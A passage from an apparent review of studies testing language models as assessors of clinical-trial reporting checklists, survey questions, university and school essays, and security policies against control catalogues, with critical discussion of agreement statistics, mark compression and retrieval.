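Studies differ on how to score a checklist item when the article doesn't mention the event it asks about. The models tested by He and colleagues often labelled such items "not applicable", but the experts labelled them non-compliant because they considered the silence itself a reporting failure. Srinivasan and colleagues' model marked one such item, 3b, as unmet, and they counted this as an error because an article can't fail to report an event that never happened. They dropped item 3b and three similar ones on changed outcomes, interim analyses and stopping a trial early.

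Either rule is defensible, but the checklist user has to put one in the prompt. Without a rule, the result may depend on the model. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance of published randomized clinical trials* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared three models using the same prompt and the same 20 trials. On average, ChatGPT-4o rated compliance at 81%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 55%. Five trials passed a 90% threshold with ChatGPT, and none did with the other two models.

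The models agreed almost perfectly on whether an article gave its background and objectives. They disagreed most on item 14b (why the trial ended or was stopped), one of the four items that Srinivasan and colleagues dropped. No human scored the 20 trials, so the comparison can't show which model was most accurate.

### Other models, medical training and prompts

CONSORT-AI adds 11 items to CONSORT for trials of AI systems. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), six GPT models applied these items to 41 trials. The best, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the trial authors' own reports on 86.5% of items and with researcher-verified ratings on 81.6%. GPT-3.5 reached about 62%. All the models did poorly on an item that asks for inclusion and exclusion criteria for the input data, where agreement averaged 48.8%. A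 trial can give criteria for its patients but not for the images or records that the AI system processes, and a model may mistake the patient criteria for input data criteria.

*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) comes close to a fair test of medical training, which LogiMed-RoB lacked. It compares Gemma 3 with MedGemma, a medical version of the same 27-billion-parameter model, using three prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, assigned the role of an expert auditor, or included worked examples. Neither the model nor the prompt meaningfully changed how well the extracted sentences matched the experts'. Both models were overconfident, especially in the auditor role.

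The 572 article-item pairs included only items that experts had found in the article, so the test can't measure whether a model notices an omission. Jeon and Lee also cut each article to 10,000 characters, around 1,500 words, which probably removed some of the sentences that experts had marked. The matching threshold was so strict that all scores were low, which would make a real difference hard to see.

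An older study also found little benefit from medical training. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025), a translation of work published in 2024, tested models on the CONSORT items for abstracts. Biomedical models generally did worse than the general models they were built from. A general model given five worked examples in the prompt did best, with 85% accuracy, but its highest scores were mainly on criteria where nearly every abstract had the same answer.

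### Partly reported, or reported somewhere else

A drug trial's article might say that patients took 20 mg once a day but give the length of treatment only in an online supplement. A model that receives only the article then has to answer a checklist item asking whether the authors report the dosing schedule.

If a paper reports the dose and frequency but not the duration, the studies would score the item differently. Under the labels that He and colleagues used, an inadequately reported item is non-compliant. Tsybulnik and colleagues would give it half a point. Laï-king and Paroubek merged "inadequately reported" with "not reported", so the answer would be "no". Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the assessor tick the dose and frequency and leave the duration blank. Splitting the item this way seems the best solution, because the answer also shows authors what to add. The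 same problem arises with a CHEERS item that asks for a study's setting, location and dates, since many papers give only some of them.

Even people can disagree about whether a text says enough to meet a checklist item. Laï-king and Paroubek cite an abstract about a programme for "children of parents with a history of depression". Experts accepted this phrase as a statement of the eligibility criteria. With one or three worked examples in the prompt, their best model answered "no", reasonably, because the phrase describes the participants but doesn't say how the researchers selected them. With five examples, it answered "yes".

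A model may correctly find that an article doesn't give the length of treatment, even though the publication reports it in a supplement the model didn't receive. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only the main results article, although the detailed methods of many trials are in a protocol or registry. The lack of supplements may also explain why, on PRISMA, Qwen3-Max marked the full search strategy as missing in 33 of the 62 systematic reviews where experts found it reported. Authors usually put search strategies in a supplement, and the model received only the converted article.

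The simplest remedy is to supply every file. Where that isn't possible, the scale needs an extra value such as "not in this file", so that nobody reads the model's answer as a finding about the authors. In one of Laï-king and Paroubek's two collections, human assessors had used a similar value for articles that named their funder outside the abstract, but Laï-king and Paroubek had to convert it to "no" because their models saw only the abstracts.

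### Yes-or-no questions about quality

A checklist with yes-or-no answers can still require judgements of quality. The Question Appraisal System (QAS-99) is a list of 27 possible problems with a draft survey question. Assessors decide, for example, whether the wording is vague, whether people are likely to know the answer, and whether the subject is sensitive. An assessor can read all of "How often do you exercise?" and still have to judge whether "exercise" is too vague.

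*Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) applied the QAS-99 checklist to 118 draft survey questions. An expert found an average of 12.1 problems per question, students found 6.3 and GPT-4 found 3.5. GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 63% of decisions, but always answering "no problem" would have produced 55% agreement. GPT-4 identified only 22% of the problems the expert flagged, while the students identified 37%. The students had written the questions themselves and may have been lenient.

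Roberts and colleagues stress that the expert's flags aren't all correct. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts agreed with one another on an average of 72% of decisions, and the first expert flagged the most problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on the same subset, flagged more problems than GPT-4. Among problems that might bias people's answers, such as sensitive wording, it found 62% of those the first expert flagged, while GPT-4 found 21%.

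Jiang's experts also chose from fixed answers, but they agreed almost perfectly. Limiting answers to "yes" or "no" does little to make judgements consistent if assessors have to decide for themselves what "vague" means.

### One report, two scoring formats

Green, Bao and colleagues compared a checklist with a graded rubric on the same documents in *Can AI Evaluate Assessment?* They wrote strong, moderate and weak versions of a fictional report on how well a degree programme in "Survival Studies" measures its students' learning. On the checklist, scorers marked whether the learning outcomes, the measures, and the use of results for improvement were each present and of at least moderate quality. The rubric divided the same three elements into seven criteria, scored from 1 to 4. ChatGPT-5 and Microsoft Copilot Pro scored each version five times in each format, and one human expert supplied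 the reference scores.

ChatGPT agreed with the expert on 87% of checklist answers and 44% of rubric scores, and Copilot on 89% and 50%. But the expert had answered "yes" to eight of the nine checklist questions, so answering "yes" every time, as Copilot did, gives 89% agreement. On the rubric, the best fixed answer is a 3 every time, which matches the expert on 38% of scores, and both models did better.

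The published scores also show how well each format separates the three versions.

| Version | Rubric average: expert | ChatGPT-5 | Copilot | Checklist total out of 3: expert | ChatGPT-5 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |

With the rubric, both models ranked the versions correctly but understated the differences between them. ChatGPT's average score for the moderate report was almost identical to the expert's, but it matched the expert on only 10 of 35 individual scores, so its errors largely cancelled out. With the checklist, Copilot gave all three versions full marks.

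The only "no" on the checklist was for the weak report's use of results, because the report proposed recruiting better students without connecting this plan to the programme's findings. The models missed this failure in nine of ten runs, apparently because they gave the report credit for containing a plan. They also wrongly accepted an exit interview as a direct measure of learning because the report labelled it as one.

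One invented report, one expert and one failed element are too little evidence to tell whether yes-or-no criteria make models more reliable. Agreement was higher on the checklist mostly because few of its questions had "no" as the right answer. A better test would use many documents that fail and apply the same criteria in both formats.

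## Marking university essays with a rubric

British universities mark essays from 0 to 100, and the bands on that scale decide the class of a degree. A mark of 70 or more is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second (a "2:1"), 50 to 59 a lower second (a "2:2"), 40 to 49 a Third, and anything lower a fail. The rubric is a levels-based scheme that describes a typical essay in each band, and the descriptions of neighbouring bands sometimes differ by only a word, such as "excellent" instead of "good".

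OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report by a team led from the University of Cambridge, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on this kind of marking. All three models were current when the team ran the test, but their developers have since released stronger ones. A group of 125 psychology students volunteered 761 essays they had submitted for their degrees between 2022 and 2025, with 133 from Cambridge, 172 from Nottingham and 456 from Manchester Metropolitan University. The reference judgement for each essay was its official mark after the university's usual moderation.

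### Twenty-seven prompts for each model

The simplest prompt told the model it was an experienced examiner at the university, marking undergraduate work. The team then varied three parts of the prompt, each at three levels.

| Part of the prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | No rubric | A short description of each band | The full rubric, with descriptions for each dimension |
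| Calibration | None | The usual distribution of marks, such as "approximately 25%" Firsts | The same, plus a warning that language models squeeze marks towards the average |
| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Assess substance, evidence and clarity separately, then give one mark | Choose a band, weigh the case for and against it, then choose a mark within it |

The prompt had three parts with three levels each, which made 27 versions per model. The researchers tested all 27 on 153 of the essays and chose the best one for each model. They then used the chosen prompts on the full collection, including those 153 essays. The reported results are therefore probably slightly too favorable, because the best of 27 prompts did well on those essays partly by chance.

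*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues from the same team, describes this stage in more detail. They chose prompts by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between the model's mark and the human one. At one university, the best combination was Gemini with the full rubric, the warning and direct marking, which had an RMSE of 5.84 and put 74% of essays in the right band. The worst was Claude with no rubric, no calibration and direct marking, with an RMSE of 10.94 and 48% of essays in the right band. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an RMSE of 6.95. At all three universities, the best combination had a lower RMSE than this baseline and the worst did not.

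No part of the prompt mattered most for every model. Rubric detail explained 57% of the variation between Gemini's prompts, while scoring strategy explained 35% for GPT and 32% for Claude. These shares are rough, since the confidence interval for the 57% runs from 29% to 78%. At another university, the combination that came closest to the examiners' marks was Gemini with the warning and no rubric. That is awkward for anyone who wants a model to apply a standard, because Gemini did best without seeing the one the examiners used.

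### How close the marks came

OpRaise combined the three models into a weighted average, giving more weight to those that had been more accurate on the 153 essays. The table gives the results for this average. The fourth column is an estimate added here, based on the spread of marks that Corsi and colleagues give for each university and assuming that the marks follow a bell curve. They don't name the universities, but one has a much wider spread than the others and is presumably Manchester Metropolitan. The other two have almost the same spread, so swapping them would hardly change the estimates.

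| University | Same band as the human mark | Average gap in marks | Average gap if every essay got the average mark (estimate) | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Across all 761 essays, the models' combined mark fell in the right band about 44% of the time. The kappas and rank correlations are well above zero, so the models' marks reflected essay quality to some extent. But the gap of 5.2 marks is unimpressive, because giving every Cambridge essay the same mark would have produced a gap only slightly larger.

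Band agreement is a crude measure on its own, because it counts a human mark of 69 and a model mark of 70 as a disagreement but a 60 and a 69 as a match. Staff and students told OpRaise that it was still the more meaningful measure, since the band is what appears on the degree certificate.

### Three models that agree with each other

To measure repeat consistency, OpRaise had each model mark the same 100 essays on each of five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%.

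The models also agreed well with one another. Weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, higher than the agreement with human markers at any of the universities. All three models chose the same band for 56% of essays, and at least two did for over 99%. On average, two models therefore agreed on the band for about 70% of essays, while the models' combined mark matched the human mark for 44%.

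Agreement like this is weak evidence of accuracy, as with the two models in the opening example that both accepted "regularly". It doesn't establish fairness either. Staff and students in OpRaise's focus groups tolerated variation between human markers but found it less acceptable in AI, and for 44% of these essays the band would have depended on which model the university had bought.

### Marks drawn towards the middle

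All three models showed central tendency bias. On average, every model gave several points less to essays that a human had marked 75 and several points more to those marked 50. Model and human marks matched, on average, in the high 50s and low 60s. OpRaise measured this bias with a compression score, where 1 means the model's marks are as spread out as the human marks. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

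A smaller study from Cardiff, Melbourne and Sheffield Hallam found the same thing with a different subject and different models. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, then combined the marks using the course's own weights. Under their fitted model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that human markers gave 50, and about 67 to one they gave 80. Even so, with only the rubric in the prompt, ChatGPT-4o's average was 1.2 marks above the human average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

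Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 models on American school essays scored from 1 to 6. The 18 open-weight models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human raters gave those scores to 85%. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1.

Models can also bunch their marks near the top of the scale. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), which used older models on 67 Italian psychology essays, Claude 3.5 gave an average mark of 29.1 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 0.57. The human marks averaged 26.3, with a standard deviation of 2.17.

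Some compression is harmless, which OpRaise's report doesn't allow for. Human marks contain errors, and errors spread the marks out. If errors account for 40% of the variance in the human marks, a marker who always gave the deserved mark would have a compression score of √0.6, or 0.77, so Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham may not reflect any bias. Gemini's 0.47 at Cambridge is too low to explain this way. Errors would have to make up 78% of the variance, and then even a perfect marker's correlation with the human marks would be only 0.47, but the models' combined marks reached 0.65.

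The gap at the extremes needs the same caution. An essay with a 75 is more likely than average to have had a generous marker, so a second human would also tend to give it a lower mark. Kay and colleagues made this effect larger by using one examiner's marks both as the reference and to pick essays covering the full range. But if the two human markers' marks correlated at 0.5 in a group averaging 66, an essay with a 50 from the first would get about 58 from the second. ChatGPT's mark of 66 is about twice as far from the original 50.

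### Why a warning and an average did not help

OpRaise warned the models that language models compress marks, and told them what share of essays usually get a First. The compression remained even with the best prompts. One likely reason is that the model marks one essay at a time. Knowing that a quarter of the essays deserve a First doesn't help it decide whether a particular essay is one of them, and it can't count how many Firsts it has already given. The team didn't test this explanation.

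The way the team chose its prompts may also have preserved the problem. When model and human marks have the same average,

RMSE² = s_h² + s_m² − 2 × r × s_h × s_m

where s_h and s_m are the standard deviations of the human and model marks and r is the correlation between them. RMSE is lowest when s_m = r × s_h. Suppose the human marks have a standard deviation of 10 and r is 0.5. A model whose marks are just as spread out has an RMSE of 10, no better than giving every essay the average. If it squeezes its marks to a standard deviation of 5, the RMSE falls to 8.7. A team that picks the prompt with the lowest RMSE will therefore tend to pick one that plays safe, and the students who lose by it are the best ones.

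Averaging the three models' scores can't correct the error if all three err in the same direction. If an essay deserves 75 and the models give it 67, 68 and 70, the average is 68.3. Rangel and Davalos found no gain from taking the median of several models' scores. Their best open-weight model had a weighted kappa of 0.604, compared with 0.594 for the median of the best three and 0.535 for the median of all 17 models that scored every essay. In *MADRAG* (2026), another study of essay scoring, debate between models did not correct the bias on its own, but adding retrieval reduced it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that averaging repeated runs of the same call made scores more stable but not more accurate.

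Stretching the scale afterwards, using some essays that people have marked, does seem to work. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each score should begin, based on the average score from their three best models and the logarithm of the essay's length. On the remaining essays, weighted kappa rose to 0.758, about the same as the 0.745 reported between human raters on that collection. With only 25 human-scored essays, kappa was 0.716.

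That is an easy fix, but most of its benefit comes from essay length. Length alone, with no language model involved, reached 0.688, while the three models' scores without length reached only 0.621. Students would soon discover that a marking system rewarded length. In Eedi's *Five Things I Learned from Daisy Christodoulou About AI and Assessment*, Christodoulou, whose company sells AI judging, says she would take 80% agreement from a model that ignores length over 95% from one that relies on it, because the higher figure would collapse once people worked this out.

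### Length and vocabulary

OpRaise found that its models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences, used a wider vocabulary, or had more words that connect ideas. These effects were small but statistically significant, while the effects on human marks were mostly negligible. Range of vocabulary had the strongest effect on the combined mark, and it affected Gemini's and Claude's marks more than GPT's.

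The University of Cambridge's press article on the study, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, describes the models' higher marks for essays with a wider vocabulary as rewarding "style over substance". The evidence is a little weaker than that, because a wide vocabulary could go along with good ideas, and a marker who cared only about ideas would then still seem to favour it. However, the human marks showed almost no such link, so if vocabulary does go along with quality, it isn't a kind of quality that these examiners rewarded. OpRaise doesn't report a direct test, in which the models would mark both an essay and a version rewritten in plainer or fancier words with the same argument.

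The school essays showed the opposite pattern for length. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, and the models' scores at only 0.42. The typical model gave the shortest fifth of essays about half a point too much and the longest fifth 0.78 points too little. Longer essays in a school test may often be more developed, while university essays usually have a word limit, which makes length less informative. Whether a model is too sensitive to length therefore depends on which markers it is compared with.

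### Why the universities differ

The models chose the right band for 63% of Cambridge essays and 35% of Manchester Metropolitan ones. The same three models marked the essays from all three universities, so the models alone can't explain the difference. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers suspect that the range of marks explains it. The range was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, and a model that tends to give middling marks does best where most marks are middling.

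This explains part of the difference. The table above estimates that the combined models beat a fixed mark by a similar proportion everywhere, between 6% and 9%. But a wide range of marks should make essays easier to rank, because the good and bad ones are further apart. The ranking was worst at Manchester Metropolitan, with a rank correlation of 0.36 against 0.65 at Cambridge, so some other factor must have affected the results there.

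The type of assignment could be the reason. All the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams, all the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework, and Nottingham had both. Coursework gives students time to polish their prose and get help with it, which might mislead a marker that responds to style. The human marks could equally be the reason. OpRaise pooled essays from 87 assignments, and if some modules had stricter markers than others, the marks would differ in ways no model could predict from the essay.

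OpRaise can't separate these explanations, because nobody marked the essays a second time for the study. The report says that agreement at Cambridge was close to what one would expect between two human markers, but that expectation doesn't come from these essays. As a benchmark, the kappa of 0.16 for bias ratings had the same weakness. It would help to have a second examiner mark a sample from each university without seeing the first mark, and to compare exams with coursework within Nottingham alone.

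Whatever the cause, the report is right to advise universities to test a system on their own essays, since a figure from one university doesn't apply to another.

### Tasks with and without a right answer

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) at Durham University compared five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with human markers on questions, short essays and plots, all in physics.

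The models marked answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to 1,151 school and textbook questions, because the team had no student scripts it could use. The rank correlation with human marks was 0.72 to 0.85 without a solution in the prompt and 0.82 to 0.89 with the official one. The models' average mark was off by 12.7% of the available marks without a solution and 8.3% with one, compared with 5.1% for the human markers.

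Giving the models the solution mostly stopped them from marking too generously. Without it, all five models gave full marks on 13 questions where the human gave none. One asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer left out air pressure, which made it nearly seven times too small, but it was neatly laid out and in the right units. With the solution, this happened on only two questions. But the number of answers that the human accepted in full and all the models gave nothing rose from 9 to 12. One of these gave a difference in length as 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4.

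The team then supplied false solutions, made by changing the correct answer, for example by a factor of ten. The average error rose to 31.6% of the available marks. In five cases, all the models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. Yeadon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models defer to a reference instead of checking the physics. That is fair, but the models were also following the prompt, which told them to compare the answer with the solution and be strict. Either way, a mistake in a mark scheme will probably carry over into the marks.

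The models also ranked plots much as the humans did. On 100 sets of 14 plots, each produced by students or AI systems, the rank correlation between the models' and the humans' total marks was between 0.84 and 0.91. The sets were fairly easy to rank because the AI-generated ones averaged 41 out of 70 and the students' averaged 64.

Each of the 55 scripts contained five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five people marked every script.

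| Who marked the essays | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 (between two humans) | 0.05 (between two humans) |
| Models, no mark scheme | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, with the mark scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, with the scheme and five marked scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The last two columns for the models compare their average mark with the average of the five humans. Without examples, these models were harsh and their marks were widely spread, the reverse of what OpRaise found, so central tendency bias isn't inevitable. The spread was wide partly because the five models differed so much in severity.

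The marked scripts, which ranged from the 5th to the 95th percentile, reduced the average gap to 3.2 marks, compared with 6.8 between two human markers. But the models still couldn't rank the essays, though they had learned roughly where marks usually fall. Judging by the published spread of the human marks and how little the humans agreed, giving every script a 66 would have missed the human average by about 2.3 marks.

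Kay and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They gave ChatGPT human marks as context, either alone or with the markers' feedback. Its averages stayed 2 to 5 marks too high, and its marks on the individual criteria were less spread out than when it had only the rubric. The worst method was to mark all 50 essays one after another in a single conversation with only the rubric, which raised the average by 7 marks and reduced the spread the most. The cause is unclear, but starting a new conversation for each essay is an easy precaution.

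### When human markers disagree as well

The human markers of the Durham essays hardly agreed with each other on which essays were better, so nobody could have matched them, and the models' failure to do so proves little. The essays may also have been too similar to rank, which would lower agreement just as it lowers an intraclass correlation.

Other collections are less extreme, and two human raters can agree quite well, judging by the 0.745 for the school essays. Han and Zheng (2026) had four people and an AI marker assess the same 97 assignments. The people were generally stricter and less consistent, because of their professional backgrounds and how they read the rubric. The AI marker's consistency doesn't show that its scores were right.

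The newest models may have closed much of the gap with human raters on school essays. On the first 50 essays in Rangel and Davalos's sample, Claude Fable 5.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734, both close to the agreement between human raters. The interval for Fable is wide, from 0.59 to 0.85, because the sample is so small, and there is no equivalent test on university essays yet.

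Universities won't let AI decide final marks soon, but a model might still help examiners choose which essays to look at again. OpRaise suggests that a large difference between a human and an AI mark could trigger a review. Yeadon and colleagues tested a similar approach, using disagreement between the five models to flag answers. On school and textbook questions, sending the 20% of answers with the most disagreement to a person would have caught 59% of the total marking error. On essays, the method did worse than picking scripts at random. Disagreement is informative when there is one right answer, because at least one of the models must then be wrong.

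### Choosing the better of two essays

All the marking so far is absolute, in that the marker looks at one essay and gives it a number. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two essays and only has to say which is better. AQA, an English exam board, explains in *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* that enough of these choices by enough judges produce a reliable ranking. Including essays on the grade boundaries turns the ranking into grades.

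The arithmetic is simple. Each essay gets a quality value, and the chance that essay A beats essay B depends on the difference between their values:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If essay A's value is 1 higher than essay B's, A should be chosen over B about 73% of the time. Software finds the values that best fit all the choices. Judges don't have to decide which essays deserve a 68, and cautious judges can't give everything a middling mark, so the method should suit models that are better at ordering essays than marking them.

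AQA's *Comparative Judgement* cites a review in which the reliability of comparative judgement with human judges ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme. These figures, too, measure only agreement.

The best direct comparison of rubric scoring with pairwise choice comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three versions of the answer to each of 30 legal tasks, with prompts designed to make one version better than the next. Practising lawyers then scored the answers with a detailed rubric and also chose between pairs of them. The lawyers' choices closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. Their rubric scores had an average correlation of only 0.150 and took more than twice as long. The same pattern held when models did the judging.

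However, the large gap depends on how the test worked. The researchers chose the intended order themselves, and a lawyer comparing two versions side by side may notice differences in format or thoroughness that the rubric wasn't written to reward. Individual choices also matched the intended order much less closely than the combined ranking did. They agreed with it 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, adds that models choosing between two texts are influenced by which comes first and which is longer. It also cites a study of US law exams in which a model that compared pairs using the rubric did no better than one that gave marks directly.

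The strongest claims in education come from a seller, No More Marking, which Christodoulou runs. The company first had models give marks against a rubric, found the results underwhelming, and switched to comparisons. Its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that it has used a mix of human and AI judges on nearly half a million pieces of school writing, and that it has yet to find a major disagreement where it thinks the AI was wrong. The company itself decided who was right in those disagreements. It is more candid about handwriting, acknowledging that the model that transcribes a pupil's script sometimes improves it, so the judges compare something the pupil didn't write.

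Comparative judgement would give a university a ranking, which doesn't tell a student which part of the rubric the essay fell short on. It also needs a good number of essays on the same question. OpRaise's collection averaged fewer than nine per assignment, though a real first-year course can have hundreds. Comparison also wouldn't correct a model's bias toward long words. None of these studies marked the same university essays both by rubric and by comparison, so the case for comparison so far rests on school writing and legal documents.

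## Checking security policies against catalogues of controls

A security control is a safeguard that a standard expects an organisation to have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes one of the largest catalogues, NIST SP 800-53, which sorts controls into 20 families such as access control, incident response and supply-chain risk. The account management control, in the access control family, requires an organisation to review its user accounts at an interval it chooses.

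Company policies rarely repeat this wording. NIST uses general terms because it writes for every kind of organisation, while a company refers to its own departments, systems and job titles. A policy might require team leads to confirm the list of joiners and leavers with the service desk each quarter, without mentioning accounts or a review. Another document may specify who follows up when a team lead forgets. Many policies also cover only part of a control, for example by requiring periodic reviews without saying who does them or how often.

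In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) built PACE, a tool for checking security policies against catalogues of controls, and tested it on the real policies of two organisations.

### From retrieved passages to a list of gaps

PACE first cuts the policies into segments of 512 tokens, which overlap by 50 tokens so that related sentences are less likely to be separated. A small model turns each segment and the text of the control into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A search then picks the segments whose numbers are closest to the control's. This search can connect "joiners and leavers" with "user accounts", which a keyword search would miss.

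Next, a language model receives the control and the retrieved segments and chooses "fully covered", "partially covered" or "not covered". For the last two, a further step lists what is missing and suggests additions. If a policy requires reviews of privileged accounts but does not say who does them or how often, the output should be "partially covered", with those two gaps listed. PACE keeps the source of every passage, so a reviewer can check the judgement against the original document.

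The labels describe only what the organisation has written down. Saha and Shukla stress that a fully covered control may still be badly implemented.

### How close PACE came to the experts

Two security researchers, with seven and four years of experience, independently labelled all 1,007 controls for both organisations to produce the reference judgements. Their kappa was 0.76 for the first organisation and 0.71 for the second, and they mostly disagreed about whether coverage was full or partial. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose "partially covered" in ambiguous cases. In the end they judged only 11% of controls fully covered in the first organisation and 13% in the second.

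PACE did best with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model and one of eight tested. Its F1, averaged over the three labels, was 88.54% for the first organisation and 82.31% for the second, and its accuracy was 90.7% and 84.9%. Always answering "not covered" would have been right for 47% and 44% of controls, so PACE did far better than a fixed answer, unlike many of the models that rated trials or marked essays. If the researchers used the labels in roughly their final proportions, their kappas imply that they first agreed on about 86% and 82% of controls. That would mean PACE matched their final judgements at least as often as they had first agreed with each other.

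Saha and Shukla compared PACE with five simpler set-ups that used the same language model.

| Set-up | F1, first organisation | F1, second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 88.5% | 82.3% |
| Semantic search with re-ranking, then one prompt | 74.2% | 69.8% |
| Semantic search, then one prompt for everything | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Keyword search, then a judgement | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Search for whole documents | 51.8% | 51.1% |
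| All policies in the prompt, no search | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Each organisation has about 80,000 words of policy, and the model did worst when it received all of them at once. Newer models handle long texts better, so this disadvantage may have shrunk. PACE and the third set-up both use semantic search, but PACE judges coverage before it looks for gaps, while the third set-up does everything in one prompt. PACE's F1 score is 24 points higher for the first organisation and 17 points higher for the second. Some of this large difference may come from the wording of the prompts, which the study didn't vary separately.

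The most serious error PACE can make is to mark a control as fully covered when it isn't, because a reviewer may never look at that control again. Saha and Shukla call this false assurance and point out that an F1 score can't reveal it. However, their published accuracy, precision and recall allow a rough estimate. Average precision is well below average recall, which suggests that many of the wrong labels were "fully covered", the smallest category. For the first organisation, PACE seems to have given that label to about 145 controls, and the experts disagreed on about 40 of them. For the second, they disagreed on about 60 of 170. Some of these labels may be defensible, since the experts chose "partially covered" when in doubt. Still, an auditor who skipped every control that PACE labelled fully covered would miss many gaps.

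The experts also rated a sample of the outputs from 1 to 5. The listed gaps averaged 4.3 and 4.1 for correctness, and the recommendations 3.7 and 3.5 for usefulness. Because the experts rated gaps that PACE had listed, these scores provide little information about the gaps it missed. Checking all 1,007 controls took about four hours and cost about $85 per organisation.

### What two organisations can show

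The accuracy figures are less precise than the large number of controls makes them look. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for each organisation if the controls were independent, but one badly worded policy can affect the judgement on a dozen controls. The margin also applies only to these two sets of policies. Two organisations are too few to estimate how much accuracy varies between organisations, and a third could fall well outside the range of 85% to 91%.

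Which organisation was harder to assess depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was 6 points lower for the second organisation, while that of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, rose from 47% to 67%. A company that chose a model based on another organisation's results could easily choose badly.

Two organisations are enough to show that the method can work on real policies. They also support the comparison between set-ups, since PACE came first and the same set-up came second at both. The policies are private, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them in training, let alone the experts' labels. With published ratings of clinical trials, there was a real possibility that the models had seen the ratings.

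### Remembering a standard or reading it

NIST SP 800-53 is free online, so the models had probably seen it in training, and PACE also put the text of each control in the prompt. The PACE results therefore can't show how much a model depends on what it learned in training and how much on the prompt. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compared the two directly.

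An expert at Stratsys, a Swedish company that sells compliance software, supplied 93 security risks. The expert matched each risk to a control in ISO/IEC 27002, the international catalogue that accompanies the ISO/IEC 27001 standard, and to a clause in guidance on NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published this guidance in June 2025.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 then had to name the right control and the right clause. In one condition they worked from memory, and in the other they picked one of the five entries that a search had found to best match the risk.

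| Right entry named, out of 93 risks | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27002, from memory | 43.0% | 86.0% | 43.0 points |
| ISO/IEC 27002, with retrieval | 79.6% | 84.9% | 5.3 points |
| NIS2 guidance, from memory | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| NIS2 guidance, with retrieval | 33.3% | 35.5% | 2.2 points |

To name a control from memory, a model must have learned in training which number goes with which subject. ISO sells its standards, so the models probably learned much of this from other people's summaries. For 40% of the risks, GPT-5.1 named the wrong control from the right chapter. Those answers were only roughly close, since one chapter contains 37 controls, but they suggest that the model had learned the general layout of the catalogue and not the details. With retrieval, the prompt contains the numbers and the text, and the model only has to compare five passages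 with the risk. Both models do that well, so how much each has memorized matters much less. The gap closed because GPT-5.1 improved, while Claude had already learned the catalogue and gained nothing.

The search found the right ISO control for 95.7% of risks. When it did, GPT-5.1 chose that control about 83% of the time and Claude about 89%. For the NIS2 guidance, the search found the right clause for only 63.4% of risks, and the models then chose it in just over half of those cases.

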